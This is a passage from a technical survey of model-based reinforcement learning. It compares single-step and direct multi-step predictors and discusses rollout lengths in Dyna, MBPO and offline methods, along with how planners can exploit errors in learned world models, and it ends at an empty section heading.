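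With one state variable, no inputs and $A = a$, the excess error $h$ steps ahead (again multiplied by $N$) is $h^2a^{2(h-1)}$ for the single-step model and $\sum_{m=0}^{h-1}(2m+1)a^{2m}$ for the direct one. At ten steps this gives:

| $a$ | Single-step | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 15.0 | 31.2 |
| 0.99 | 83.5 | 88.5 |

The direct model estimates the ten-step effect $a^{10}$ by comparing states ten steps apart, with ten disturbances in between. The single-step model estimates $a$ from neighbouring states, with only one disturbance in between, and its rollout raises the estimate to the tenth power. If $a$ is 0.5, the result is close to zero even when the estimate is somewhat off. The single-step model loses this advantage as $a$ approaches 1. In systems with several state variables, it keeps some of the advantage as long as the effect of past values still fades over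 time for at least one variable.

The difference between the two methods can be too small to matter. With $a = 0.9$ and 1,000 data points, the excess error at ten steps is 0.015 for iterating a one-step model and 0.031 for predicting ten steps directly, while disturbances of variance 1 add 4.6 that no model can remove. The choice matters more when data are scarce or there are many inputs.

Somalwar and colleagues proved that the model trained with a multi-step loss always lies between the other two, or ties with one of them. It benefits from using the same dynamics at every step, but its targets contain accumulated disturbances. Benechehab and colleagues found that a multi-step loss helps with noisy data, but their noise was in the measurements, while the disturbances here change the state itself.

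### When part of the state is hidden

If the sensors miss part of the state, or are noisy, the current observation isn't enough for the best prediction. All three predictors then keep some error however much data they have, and the ranking reverses. Let $L(G)$ be the average squared error over $H$ steps for a predictor with coefficient matrix $G$. Without control inputs, the errors that remain satisfy

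$$\underbrace{\min_G L(G)}_{\text{direct}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{G\in S} L(G)}_{\text{multi-step loss}} \;\le\; \underbrace{L(\tilde G)}_{\text{single-step}},$$

where $S$ contains only the coefficients that a rollout of some one-step model could produce. The direct model can use any coefficients. The multi-step loss finds the best ones in $S$, and single-step training picks the member of $S$ with the lowest one-step error, $\tilde G$.

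For prediction $h$ steps ahead, the direct and single-step coefficients approach

$$CA^h\Sigma_xC^\top\Sigma_y^{-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (CA\Sigma_xC^\top\Sigma_y^{-1})^h,$$

where $\Sigma_y$ is the long-run covariance of the observations. The single-step model raises the whole expression to the power $h$, including the part that comes from incomplete observation.

In Somalwar and colleagues' example, two variables each keep 0.9 of their value at every step, and the second also pushes the first. The sensor measures only the first, with some noise. Because the hidden push persists, successive observations have a correlation of 0.99, and the single-step model treats this as the rate at which the system forgets. The formulas give these errors as a share of the observations' variance, so that always predicting the average would score 1:

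| Steps ahead | Single-step coefficient | Direct coefficient | Single-step error | Direct error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 1.00 |

At 20 steps, the single-step rollout is already worse than predicting the average. The direct model isn't much use by then either, but it has learned to give the present observation little weight when predicting that far ahead.

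Giving a one-step model a memory is an alternative to direct prediction. The model could then estimate the hidden variable from earlier observations, which the predictors above don't use. If the estimate were good, the problem would be closer to the fully observed case, where single-step training does better.

Both rankings also held in a small nonlinear simulation in which the square of one variable drives another. The simulation used 200 datasets of 300 observations each and horizons of 5 to 25 steps.

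### What changes when the predictions control the system

A controller observes the system again after every action, so the most accurate long forecast doesn't necessarily give the best control. Somalwar and colleagues tested this with model-predictive control, which planned inputs to keep both the predicted observations and the inputs small over the next $H$ steps.

They proved that, when the full state is observed and the dataset is large, single-step training leads to an excess control cost no higher than training with a multi-step loss does, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with $H$. In a simulation with $H = 20$, the single-step model again did best. The direct model came second, and the model trained with the multi-step loss came last even though it predicts more accurately than the direct model. They have not yet developed a theory of how the direct model compares in control.

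When part of the state is hidden, a biased model can produce a controller that makes the system unstable, which makes the control cost infinite. In one simulated system, only the direct model led to stable control. In another, where the influence of past values on the observed variable fades faster, the single-step model failed only when it had little data. One proposed explanation is that errors over a long horizon come mostly from the slowest-fading parts of the motion, which are also the parts a controller must get right to keep the system stable. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is a few simulated examples.

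### Recursive and one-call predictions in text

Text environments usually reveal only part of their state, so the linear results would favour direct prediction there. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the approaches on simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), text adventures (Jericho) and a simulated company (CEO-Bench). All the models they trained started from the same four-billion-parameter language model.

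Their recursive models make ordinary rollouts, and their direct models predict only the final outcome. Their own method takes all the actions in one call, as a direct model does, but it lists the changes each action causes. Program code then applies these changes to the starting state, which gives every intermediate state without feeding any of them back to the model. The model still conditions on the changes it has already written, so an early mistake can affect later ones.

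In CEO-Bench each step is a week, and the score is 100 minus the average percentage error in the company's cash, subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues. In these comparisons, each pair had the same data and the same type of training:

| Input and method | 1 week | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, recursive | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| Full history, direct | 89.0 | 82.7 | 74.8 |
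| Written summary, recursive | 92.2 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| Written summary, list of changes | 92.8 | 87.5 | 76.8 |

The direct model's average advantage was only 0.8 points with the full history as input. With a written summary of the state, the list of changes led by 2.3 points after the models were trained on a stronger model's examples, and by 3.1 points after further training with reinforcement learning.

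In the one-week column, neither model has fed any predictions back into itself yet, but the direct model is still 3.4 points behind, probably because it has to learn many horizons at once. The pattern was the same in the text adventures, where the recursive model matched the game's text better at 1 and 5 steps and the direct model did better from 10 steps on. In the science experiments, though, the direct model was ahead at every horizon.

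Avoiding recursion and writing out the intermediate changes both helped. In CEO-Bench, with the same training rewards, listing the changes averaged 86.6, while predicting the final state directly averaged 83.5. Adding a reward for accurate intermediate states raised the average for listing changes to 87.4.

The researchers also inserted a false fact into the starting summary, a loss of $5,000 a week, and measured how far the score fell:

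| Model | 1 week | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | Average over ten horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 8.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| List of changes, before reinforcement learning | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| List of changes, fully trained | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

An irrelevant false fact had almost no effect on any of the models. In the recursive model, the damage from the false loss persisted, varying between 8 and 14 points without growing steadily.

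This fits the idea that recursion carries errors forward, but recursion can't explain the differences at one week, when each model has made a single prediction. Less damage isn't always a good sign, either. A company that really lost $5,000 a week would have $50,000 less after ten weeks, so a model that treated the false fact as true should do worse over time. The fully trained model may detect that the fact is false, or it may give too little weight to that part of the summary. Testing the model with a true fact of the same kind would help distinguish these explanations.

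Wang, Gao and colleagues tested whether the models respond to *actions*. They continued the histories of 60 simulated companies under three different strategies and compared each prediction with all three outcomes. Only the fully trained model reliably predicted the outcome of the actions it was given more closely than the comparison forecaster, which ignored the actions. In one example, a company that spent heavily on growth ended with about $250,000 in cash. The model predicted $595,000, which was far too high but well below its forecasts of about $805,000 for the other two strategies. Versions that wrote the same list of changes but had no reward for intermediate states showed no such sensitivity, so the improvement came from the training, not from making the prediction in one call.

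## How long should rollouts be when a policy is trained inside a model?

In 1990 Sutton introduced the idea of training a policy partly on a model's predicted transitions, under the name *Dyna*. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, describe the basic version. The agent learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every real step it does the following:

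1. Update $Q$ with the real transition.
2. Update the model with the same transition.
3. Pick a state visited earlier and an action, and use the model to predict the reward and the next state.
4. Update $Q$ with the predicted transition as if it were real, then repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.

Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The $Q$ in the target is the agent's own estimate of everything that happens after $s'$. Researchers call this use of one estimate to train another *bootstrapping*.

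The original Dyna predicted only one step from each real state. A longer rollout gives the policy more new experience because it shows the results of several of the policy's own actions. But its later states are less accurate, so more of that experience is wrong.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) analysed this trade-off and introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO uses *branched rollouts*, which start from randomly chosen states in the recorded data and follow the current policy for $k$ steps. These rollouts can be much shorter than the task, whereas a rollout from the start of an episode has to last as long as the task, which is 1,000 steps in the paper's benchmarks.

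Let $\eta[\pi]$ be the expected return (total discounted reward) of policy $\pi$ in the environment and $\hat\eta[\pi]$ its return in full-length model rollouts. Let $\epsilon_m$ bound the model's average total variation error on states visited by the policy that collected the data, and let $\epsilon_\pi$ bound the total variation distance between that policy's actions and the new policy's. For rewards of at most $r_{\max}$,

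$$\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - r_{\max}\left[\frac{2\gamma(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The model error is multiplied by the squared horizon, as in the simulation lemma. For branched rollouts, two of the terms in the bound combine and it becomes

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

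where $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on states that the *new* policy visits. The term with $\gamma^k$ is the cost of starting from an older policy's data. It shrinks as rollouts get longer, while the cost of model error grows in proportion to $k$.

The error $\epsilon_{m'}$ is unknown until the new policy has run on the real system, so Janner and colleagues first replaced it with a pessimistic substitute, $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, and added a constant to the bound. Each additional rollout step then lowers the penalty for old data by at most $\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the penalty for model error by at least twice that. The best length is therefore always $k = 0$, which means not using the model, even if it makes no errors on its training distribution.

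The substitute assumes that model error rises very quickly as the policy changes. To check this, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and measured the model's error on each later version without retraining it. The error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data. With a measured value of $\epsilon_{m'}$, extending a rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps is worthwhile as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 11 steps if $\epsilon_{m'}$ is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05.

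The bound is much too loose to set $k$ in practice. With rewards of at most 1, it allows the return at 69 steps to be off by about 1,690, although no return can exceed 100. The analysis does show why a moderately accurate model can be worth using.

In the experiments, MBPO used an ensemble of seven networks and generated 400 rollouts for every real step. Rollouts stayed at 1 step on three of the six simulated tasks. During training, they grew from 1 to 15 steps for a one-legged robot called Hopper, and from 1 to 25 for the four-legged Ant and a humanoid. MBPO builds on a model-free method called soft actor-critic (SAC). On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million.

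Janner and colleagues then varied the design on Hopper:

- Giving SAC as many updates per real step as MBPO, but no model data, sped up learning only marginally.
- Keeping rollouts at one step throughout preserved much of MBPO's advantage.
- The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but they led to worse policies than shorter ones.
- At 500 steps, rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

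In a one-step rollout, the model never receives its own prediction as input, so errors cannot compound. The benefit must come from simulating the current policy's actions in previously visited states. Longer rollouts added comparatively little, at least on this task.

### Looking less far ahead

A policy trained on short rollouts still takes long-term rewards into account, because the bootstrapped value at the end of each rollout estimates all later rewards. Shortening the rollout therefore doesn't change the *effective planning horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies the effect of shortening this horizon.

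Their agent plans with a discount factor $\gamma$ that is lower than the one used to judge it, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. It knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and estimates the transitions from $n$ samples of each state and action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting loss of value is at most

$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

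The difference in parentheses is the loss from ignoring distant rewards. The rest is the loss from using an inaccurate model, which shrinks with more data and grows with $\gamma$. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\Pi_\gamma$ is the set of policies that would be optimal under some possible transition function. This set grows with $\gamma$, so planning with a larger $\gamma$ is more likely to select a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting. In their simulations, the best $\gamma$ for planning rose as the amount of data increased.

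A planner with a lower $\gamma$ gives little weight to distant rewards, whereas MBPO estimates them with $Q$. MBPO's policy can therefore work towards rewards far beyond the end of a rollout, but the estimate can be wrong.

### Bootstrapping from states that can't occur

A wrong prediction can do lasting damage if the agent bootstraps from it. Aminmansour and colleagues illustrate this with BorderWorld, a flat area containing a goal and surrounded by a border the agent can't enter. Moving west lowers the agent's horizontal coordinate almost everywhere, so a neural network may predict the same change next to the border and place the agent inside it. The target for the real state then includes the value of an impossible state. If $Q$ starts out high for unvisited states, the agent learns to walk into the border. Real experience can't correct the impossible state's value because the agent can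 never visit it.

They call such values *hallucinated* and propose that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states impedes learning. Values can be just as arbitrary in states that are possible but rarely visited.

A one-step rollout is enough to cause the problem. A longer one may reduce it, because a rollout that continues from the border back into the open area also updates the value of the border position. But this correction can take a long time.

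The proposed remedy is to run the model backwards. A *predecessor model* takes a real state and predicts an earlier state and action that could have led to it, and repeating this gives a path that ends in a real state. The agent updates the value of each simulated state towards the predicted rewards plus the value of the real state at the end. Impossible states may still get wrong values, but no real state's value is updated towards those values. In BorderWorld with an imperfect model, this method succeeded where earlier forms of Dyna failed, and the pattern was similar on three classic benchmarks.

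The right answer for a predecessor model changes as the policy learns, because if two states lead to the same next state, the more likely predecessor is the one the policy visits more often. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the model's data with a fixed policy. When $Q$ is a neural network, updating the value of an impossible state can also change the values of real states nearby.

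### Short rollouts can fail in a perfect model

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed dataset and can't try actions on the real system. Many offline methods use short branched rollouts like MBPO's and subtract a penalty from the reward where the ensemble's predictions are uncertain. The designers of these methods justify the penalty as protection against model error.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. MOBILE is a leading method of this kind, and RAVL is their own. A score of 100 is expert performance:

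| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

MOBILE failed on two of these three datasets when the learned model was replaced with the true simulator, which has no model error. The uncertainty penalty also fell to zero, because the true simulator has no uncertainty, and the penalty had evidently been preventing some other problem.

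Sims and colleagues trace the failure to *edge-of-reach* states, which a rollout can reach at its last step but never earlier, whatever the policy. Such a state appears in the simulated data only as a next state, so its value is used in the targets for other states, but no update ever corrects it. Training the policy to choose actions with high $Q$ leads it to states whose values are too high, and the overestimates spread to other states.

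They reproduced this in a small two-dimensional world with exact dynamics, where they changed ordinary training only by cutting rollouts from 30 steps to 10. The estimated values grew without limit and the policy ignored the rewards. Supplying the correct value at edge-of-reach states, which affected only 0.4% of states during training, solved the problem completely. Model error could not explain the inflated values on the robot benchmarks either, because values that large would have required predicted rewards of around $10^8$, and the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10.

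RAVL keeps the short rollouts but trains several $Q$ functions and bootstraps from the lowest estimate. The estimates differ most in states that none of the functions has been trained on, so taking the minimum lowers the targets there and changes them little elsewhere.

### Infoprop: stopping when a rollout is too corrupted

MBPO uses the same rollout length from every state, although a model may be accurate for a hundred steps from one state and unreliable after three from another. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) proposes Infoprop, which sets the length of each rollout separately and also changes how the model takes a step.

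Each network in an ensemble like MBPO's predicts an average next state and the amount of random noise around it. The usual method picks one network at random at every step and samples from its prediction. This mixes the environment's noise with *epistemic uncertainty*, the networks' disagreement due to limited data, so the rollouts spread out more than real trajectories do. Infoprop separates the two at every step:

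1. Combine the networks' predictions into one estimate of the real next-state distribution, with mean $\bar\mu$ and noise variance $\bar\Sigma$.
2. Measure how far the networks' means scatter around $\bar\mu$. This gives the epistemic variance $\Sigma^\Delta$.
3. Sample a next state $\hat{s}$ in the usual way, from a randomly chosen network.
4. Use $\hat{s}$ as a noisy measurement of the real next state, work out which real states are likely given that measurement, and sample the rollout's next state from them.
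5. Compute the entropy of the distribution in step 4, which measures how uncertain the real next state remains, and add it to a running total.
6. Stop if the entropy of this step or the running total is too high.

For a single state variable, the distribution in step 4 has mean $\bar\mu + K(\hat{s} - \bar\mu)$ and variance $(1-K)\bar\Sigma$, where $K = \bar\Sigma/(\bar\Sigma + \Sigma^\Delta)$. If the noise variance $\bar\Sigma$ and the epistemic variance $\Sigma^\Delta$ are both 1, the usual method produces a variance of 2. Infoprop moves the sample halfway back to the mean and adds noise of variance 0.5, which gives a total variance of 1, matching the environment's. If the networks agree perfectly, $K$ is 1 and the sample doesn't move.

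The limits in step 6 are set separately for each state variable, using the model's entropies on the real data. The limit for a single step is the 99th percentile of those entropies. The limit for the running total is 100 times the 1st percentile, so a rollout can last about 100 steps only if nearly all of its predictions are among the model's most certain.

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared MBPO and Infoprop rollouts on Hopper after 120,000 real steps. The MBPO rollouts were widely scattered after 11 steps, while some Infoprop rollouts ran to 100 steps and still resembled the real data. Across the benchmark tasks, policies trained with Infoprop clearly outperformed those trained with MBPO and did at least as well as those trained with MACURA. MACURA is an earlier method that also adapts the rollout length but caps it at 10 steps. Infoprop's rollouts were longer than those of both methods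 on every task except Ant.

On the humanoid, however, learning was unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues think this is mainly because the networks that estimate values overfit and lose their ability to learn, so more accurate rollouts are not enough by themselves.

Infoprop also assumes that the networks are right on average. If they all make the same mistake, $\Sigma^\Delta$ is small, so the rollout continues despite the error.

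### Rollouts of hundreds of steps

Ni and colleagues argue that offline training without pessimism needs long rollouts. Their method, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty. It trains an ensemble of 100 networks as a sample of the environments that could have produced the data, and uses one randomly chosen network for each whole rollout. The policy has a memory and learns to do well on average over the networks, so it can work out during an episode which kind of environment it is in. Unlike Infoprop, which removes the networks' disagreement from its rollouts, NEUBAY keeps it so that the policy learns to handle it.

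The argument for long rollouts comes from the target that they produce. After $H$ steps it is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat{r}_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q(\hat{h}_{t+H}, \hat{a}_{t+H}),$$

where the $\hat{r}$ are predicted rewards and $\hat{h}$ is the history that the policy remembers. Any overestimate in the final $Q$ counts only with weight $\gamma^H$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Ni and colleagues turn this into a bound by extending a result of Sims and colleagues. But the bound measures error relative to the policy's value *in the model*, so it doesn't include the cost of the model being wrong.

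NEUBAY limits compounding error with layer normalization and a stopping rule. A rollout ends when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the training data. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts lasted 256 to 1,000 steps.

A stricter stopping rule, which shortens the rollouts, lowered the scores dramatically:

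| Rollouts stop when disagreement exceeds | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| The highest value in the data | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| The 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| The 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |

The estimated values in the failed runs were far above the returns the policies achieved, as the argument predicts. The size of the effect is less certain, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for the most permissive rule and didn't retune them for the stricter ones. Ensemble size mattered less. With 20 networks instead of 100, the D4RL locomotion score fell to 71.6, and with 5 to 65.9.

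Compared with other methods, the results are good but not the best on average:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best other model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robotic hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, navigation (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY scored highest on 7 of the 33 datasets, significantly so on three. It did best on poor-quality data and on data that covered a moderate range of behaviour, and worst on data that covered a narrow range. On one narrow Hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible in a truly offline application.

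### Why the best length differs

The preference for short rollouts and the case for long ones fit together if the right length depends on two errors: how fast the predicted rewards go wrong, and how wrong the value at the end is. Suppose the error in predicted reward grows by $c$ with every step, and the value at the end of the rollout is off by $E$, wherever the rollout stops. Extending the rollout from $H$ to $H+1$ steps adds $\gamma^H cH$ of reward error and removes $\gamma^H(1-\gamma)E$ of value error. It is therefore worth extending as long as

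$$cH < (1-\gamma)E.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 0.001$, the best length is 10 steps if the value estimate is off by 1, and 500 steps if it is off by 50. The best length for the same model can therefore be in the range used by MBPO or the range used by NEUBAY, depending on how accurate the value estimates are.

MBPO keeps collecting real data. If its policy heads for a reachable state with an inflated value, the agent visits that state and the new data correct the value, which keeps $E$ small. An offline agent can't collect new data, so it needs either a pessimistic value estimate at the end of the rollout or a rollout long enough that this value hardly matters.

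Other offline methods support this explanation. According to Ni and colleagues, MOReL used rollouts of up to 500 steps despite severe compounding error. It ends any rollout that enters an uncertain region and applies a large penalty, so it never bootstraps from such a region. The more recent ADM-v2 runs rollouts for the full 1,000 steps of an episode and doesn't need to bootstrap, but it performs well only with an uncertainty penalty.

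MBPO and NEUBAY also differ in their models and stopping rules, and both affect $c$. MBPO's ablation used a fixed length, so its 200-step rollouts continued even after a prediction had gone badly wrong. NEUBAY stops a rollout at that point if the networks disagree, and layer normalization keeps the predicted states from growing without bound. The finding that 200 steps were too many on Hopper may therefore not apply to a better model with an adaptive stopping rule.

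RAVL, which uses short rollouts and pessimistic values, averages 77.3 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. NEUBAY, which uses long rollouts and no pessimism, averages 80.1. These similar scores suggest that controlling the error in the final value matters more than rollout length. A direct test would compare both designs using the same model. Ni and colleagues changed the penalty and the stopping rule only one at a time, so their ablations leave out short rollouts with a penalty, the combination that most offline methods use.

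## What does a planner do with a model's errors?

A planner compares many action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. That sequence may rank first because the model is wrong about it. Researchers use the term *model exploitation* for cases where a planner or policy chooses actions because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for them. A policy trained inside a model drifts towards overvalued states over many updates, while a planner can choose a plan that leads to them in a single decision.

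Suppose a planner can choose between three plans, and two different models predict their costs:

| Plan | True cost | Predicted by model 1 | Predicted by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| C | 5 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

With model 1, the planner picks plan C, which has a true cost of 5, instead of plan A, which has a true cost of 1. The loss is 4, although two of the model's three predictions were good. Model 2's errors are the same size, 1.5 on average, but with it the planner picks plan A and has no loss. The only difference is that model 1 underestimates the cost of plan C and model 2 overestimates it.

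### A bound on the planner's loss

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* bounds the loss by twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of an action sequence $u$, $\hat{D}(u)$ its predicted cost, and $g$ the largest difference between the two over all the plans the planner considers. The planner picks $\hat{u}$, which has the lowest predicted cost, while $u^*$ has the lowest true cost. Then

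$$D(\hat{u}) \;\le\; \hat{D}(\hat{u}) + g \;\le\; \hat{D}(u^*) + g \;\le\; D(u^*) + 2g.$$

The first and last steps hold because the true and predicted costs of a plan never differ by more than $g$. The middle step holds because no plan has a lower predicted cost than $\hat{u}$. The loss can reach $2g$. If two plans have true costs of 1 and 3 and the model predicts 2 for both, then $g$ is 1 and the planner may choose the worse plan, for a loss of 2.

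In the three-plan example $g$ is 4.2 for both models, so the bound is 8.4 for both. The paper also proves a tighter bound that distinguishes them. It calls a plan whose cost the model underestimates a *hole*, and the size of the underestimate is the hole's depth. The loss is at most the overestimate at the best plan plus the depth of the deepest hole, which is 0.2 + 4.2 = 4.4 for model 1 and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for model 2.

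Overestimates can matter too, although the paper concludes that only underestimates do. If a model predicted a cost of 6 for plan A and was right about the others, the planner would pick plan B, whose cost is 1 higher than plan A's true cost. But an overestimate does harm only at the best plans, and a planner with thousands of candidates can often find another that is nearly as good. An underestimate at any of those thousands can lead the planner to choose that plan.

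You can't learn much from a test set about how deep the holes are, for the same reasons that you can't use one to limit a model's maximum error. The paper argues that a linear model has no holes, because its predicted cost is a bowl with one minimum. But that minimum can be in the wrong place. For example, a linear model fitted to movement in an open room will predict that an agent can walk through the wall.

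### Why validation error is a poor guide to control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. *Objective mismatch* means that training optimises one quantity, usually the likelihood of the next state, in the hope of improving another, the reward.

One study compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 models of the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. Models with higher likelihood on expert trajectories tended to earn more reward. This relationship disappeared when likelihood was measured on data spread over the whole state space. A model can evidently be inaccurate in most of the state space and still control well, provided it is accurate in the states the controller visits.

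They also searched for an accurate model that led to poor control. They started from a cart-and-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, and changed only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood slightly improved. This shows that such models exist close to good ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often finds them.

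*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* reports almost no rank correlation (0.024) between validation loss and planning success across all runs on two tasks. The correlation with success was 0.62 for a score that measured rollout accuracy on states the planner could reach. Within one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded 90% of the time and the one before it 98%. On PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, three models trained in the same way from different random starting points had validation losses of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but success rates between 78% and 92%.

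These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Every success rate is an even percentage, which suggests that each model was tested on 50 episodes. If so, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, and chance could account for much of the 14-point spread. The validation losses were also too similar to reveal much of a relationship with success. With only a dozen runs, even a correlation of 0.62 is barely distinguishable from zero. In practice, choosing models by the score for reachable states was no better than choosing them by success.

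So validation loss is probably a poor way to choose between models that are all fairly good. A large reduction in error might still change control.

### Searching harder can make the plan worse

A longer search normally finds a better plan, but it also gives the planner more errors to choose from. Suppose good plans cost 1 and the model's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Bad plans cost 2, but they are unfamiliar and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest predicted costs are on average:

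| Plans considered | Best-looking good plan | Best-looking bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of each | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 of each | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The small search usually finds a good plan and the large one a bad plan, even though both use the same model and its errors average zero.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in latent world models. Their main planner was the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this 30 times. They ran the plan in the simulator after every iteration. In one task, Wall, an agent must go through a door into another room. With DINO-WM, a world model built on a pretrained image encoder, success on Wall peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost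 fell throughout.

Tian and colleagues calculated how often a planner's final plan failed on problems that some earlier plan had solved. The rate was 52% on the Wall problems. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, it was between 14% and 68% for seven and at most 8% for the other six, so model exploitation is common but far from universal.

How much a planner exploits the model also depends on how it searches. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) compared CEM with gradient descent on the actions. On the cart-and-pole task, which has a single control, neither planner exploited the model noticeably. On HalfCheetah both did, and the problem was much worse with gradient descent. When the planner replanned at every step, its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. The model was an ensemble, but averaging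 over its networks did not prevent this.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast with DINO-WM. In PointMaze, a maze task, the gap between the true and predicted distance to the goal grew as gradient descent continued, while CEM had practically no gap. But Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost none of the problems it had solved in PointMaze, so its apparent robustness there doesn't carry over to Wall.

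### Does training on rollouts help a planner?

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* states as a theorem that training on rollouts lowers prediction error but leaves control success unchanged, because the holes lie off the data. Talvitie's experiments seem to contradict this, because self-correction turned a useless model of the game Shooter into one that supported good play. The two set-ups differ in almost every respect that matters:

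| | Shooter | PushT |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Averages 50 random rollouts for each possible first action | Searches for the best of many action sequences with CEM |
| Length of a planning rollout | 15 steps | 5 steps |
| Model | Can't represent the moving bullseyes, and its rollouts soon fall apart | Neural network with low one-step error |
| Actions in training rollouts | Random, as in planning | Taken from expert recordings |
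| Effect of training on rollouts | From failure to a good policy | From 84.7% to 91.3% success |

Talvitie's planner hardly searches. It chooses only the first action, and averaging over random continuations gives it little chance to find model errors it could exploit. Its training rollouts use the same kind of actions as its planning rollouts, and half of the training rollouts start from states and actions that the current planner reached. Rollout training therefore corrects the model on much the same inputs that the planner will use. CEM, by contrast, tries actions that no expert took, and rollout training on expert data does not correct the model's predictions for those actions.

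The results are compatible, but the theorem is too strong. Rollout training should help when drift along ordinary action sequences ruins the plan, and do much less about errors that only a search would find. Even the experiments reported with the theorem don't show unchanged success. Average success on PushT rose by 6.6 points, although one weak model explains part of the difference and three models per method are too few to be sure. On the other task, a navigation problem with success already near 88%, the two methods were about equal. The results from Lutter and colleagues described earlier also count against the theorem, because they planned with model-predictive control and needed a multi-step loss for high reward on two tasks.

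Talvitie expected self-correction to remain useful with more sophisticated planners but didn't test it. Running CEM on Shooter with both kinds of model would test this directly.

### What replanning fixes

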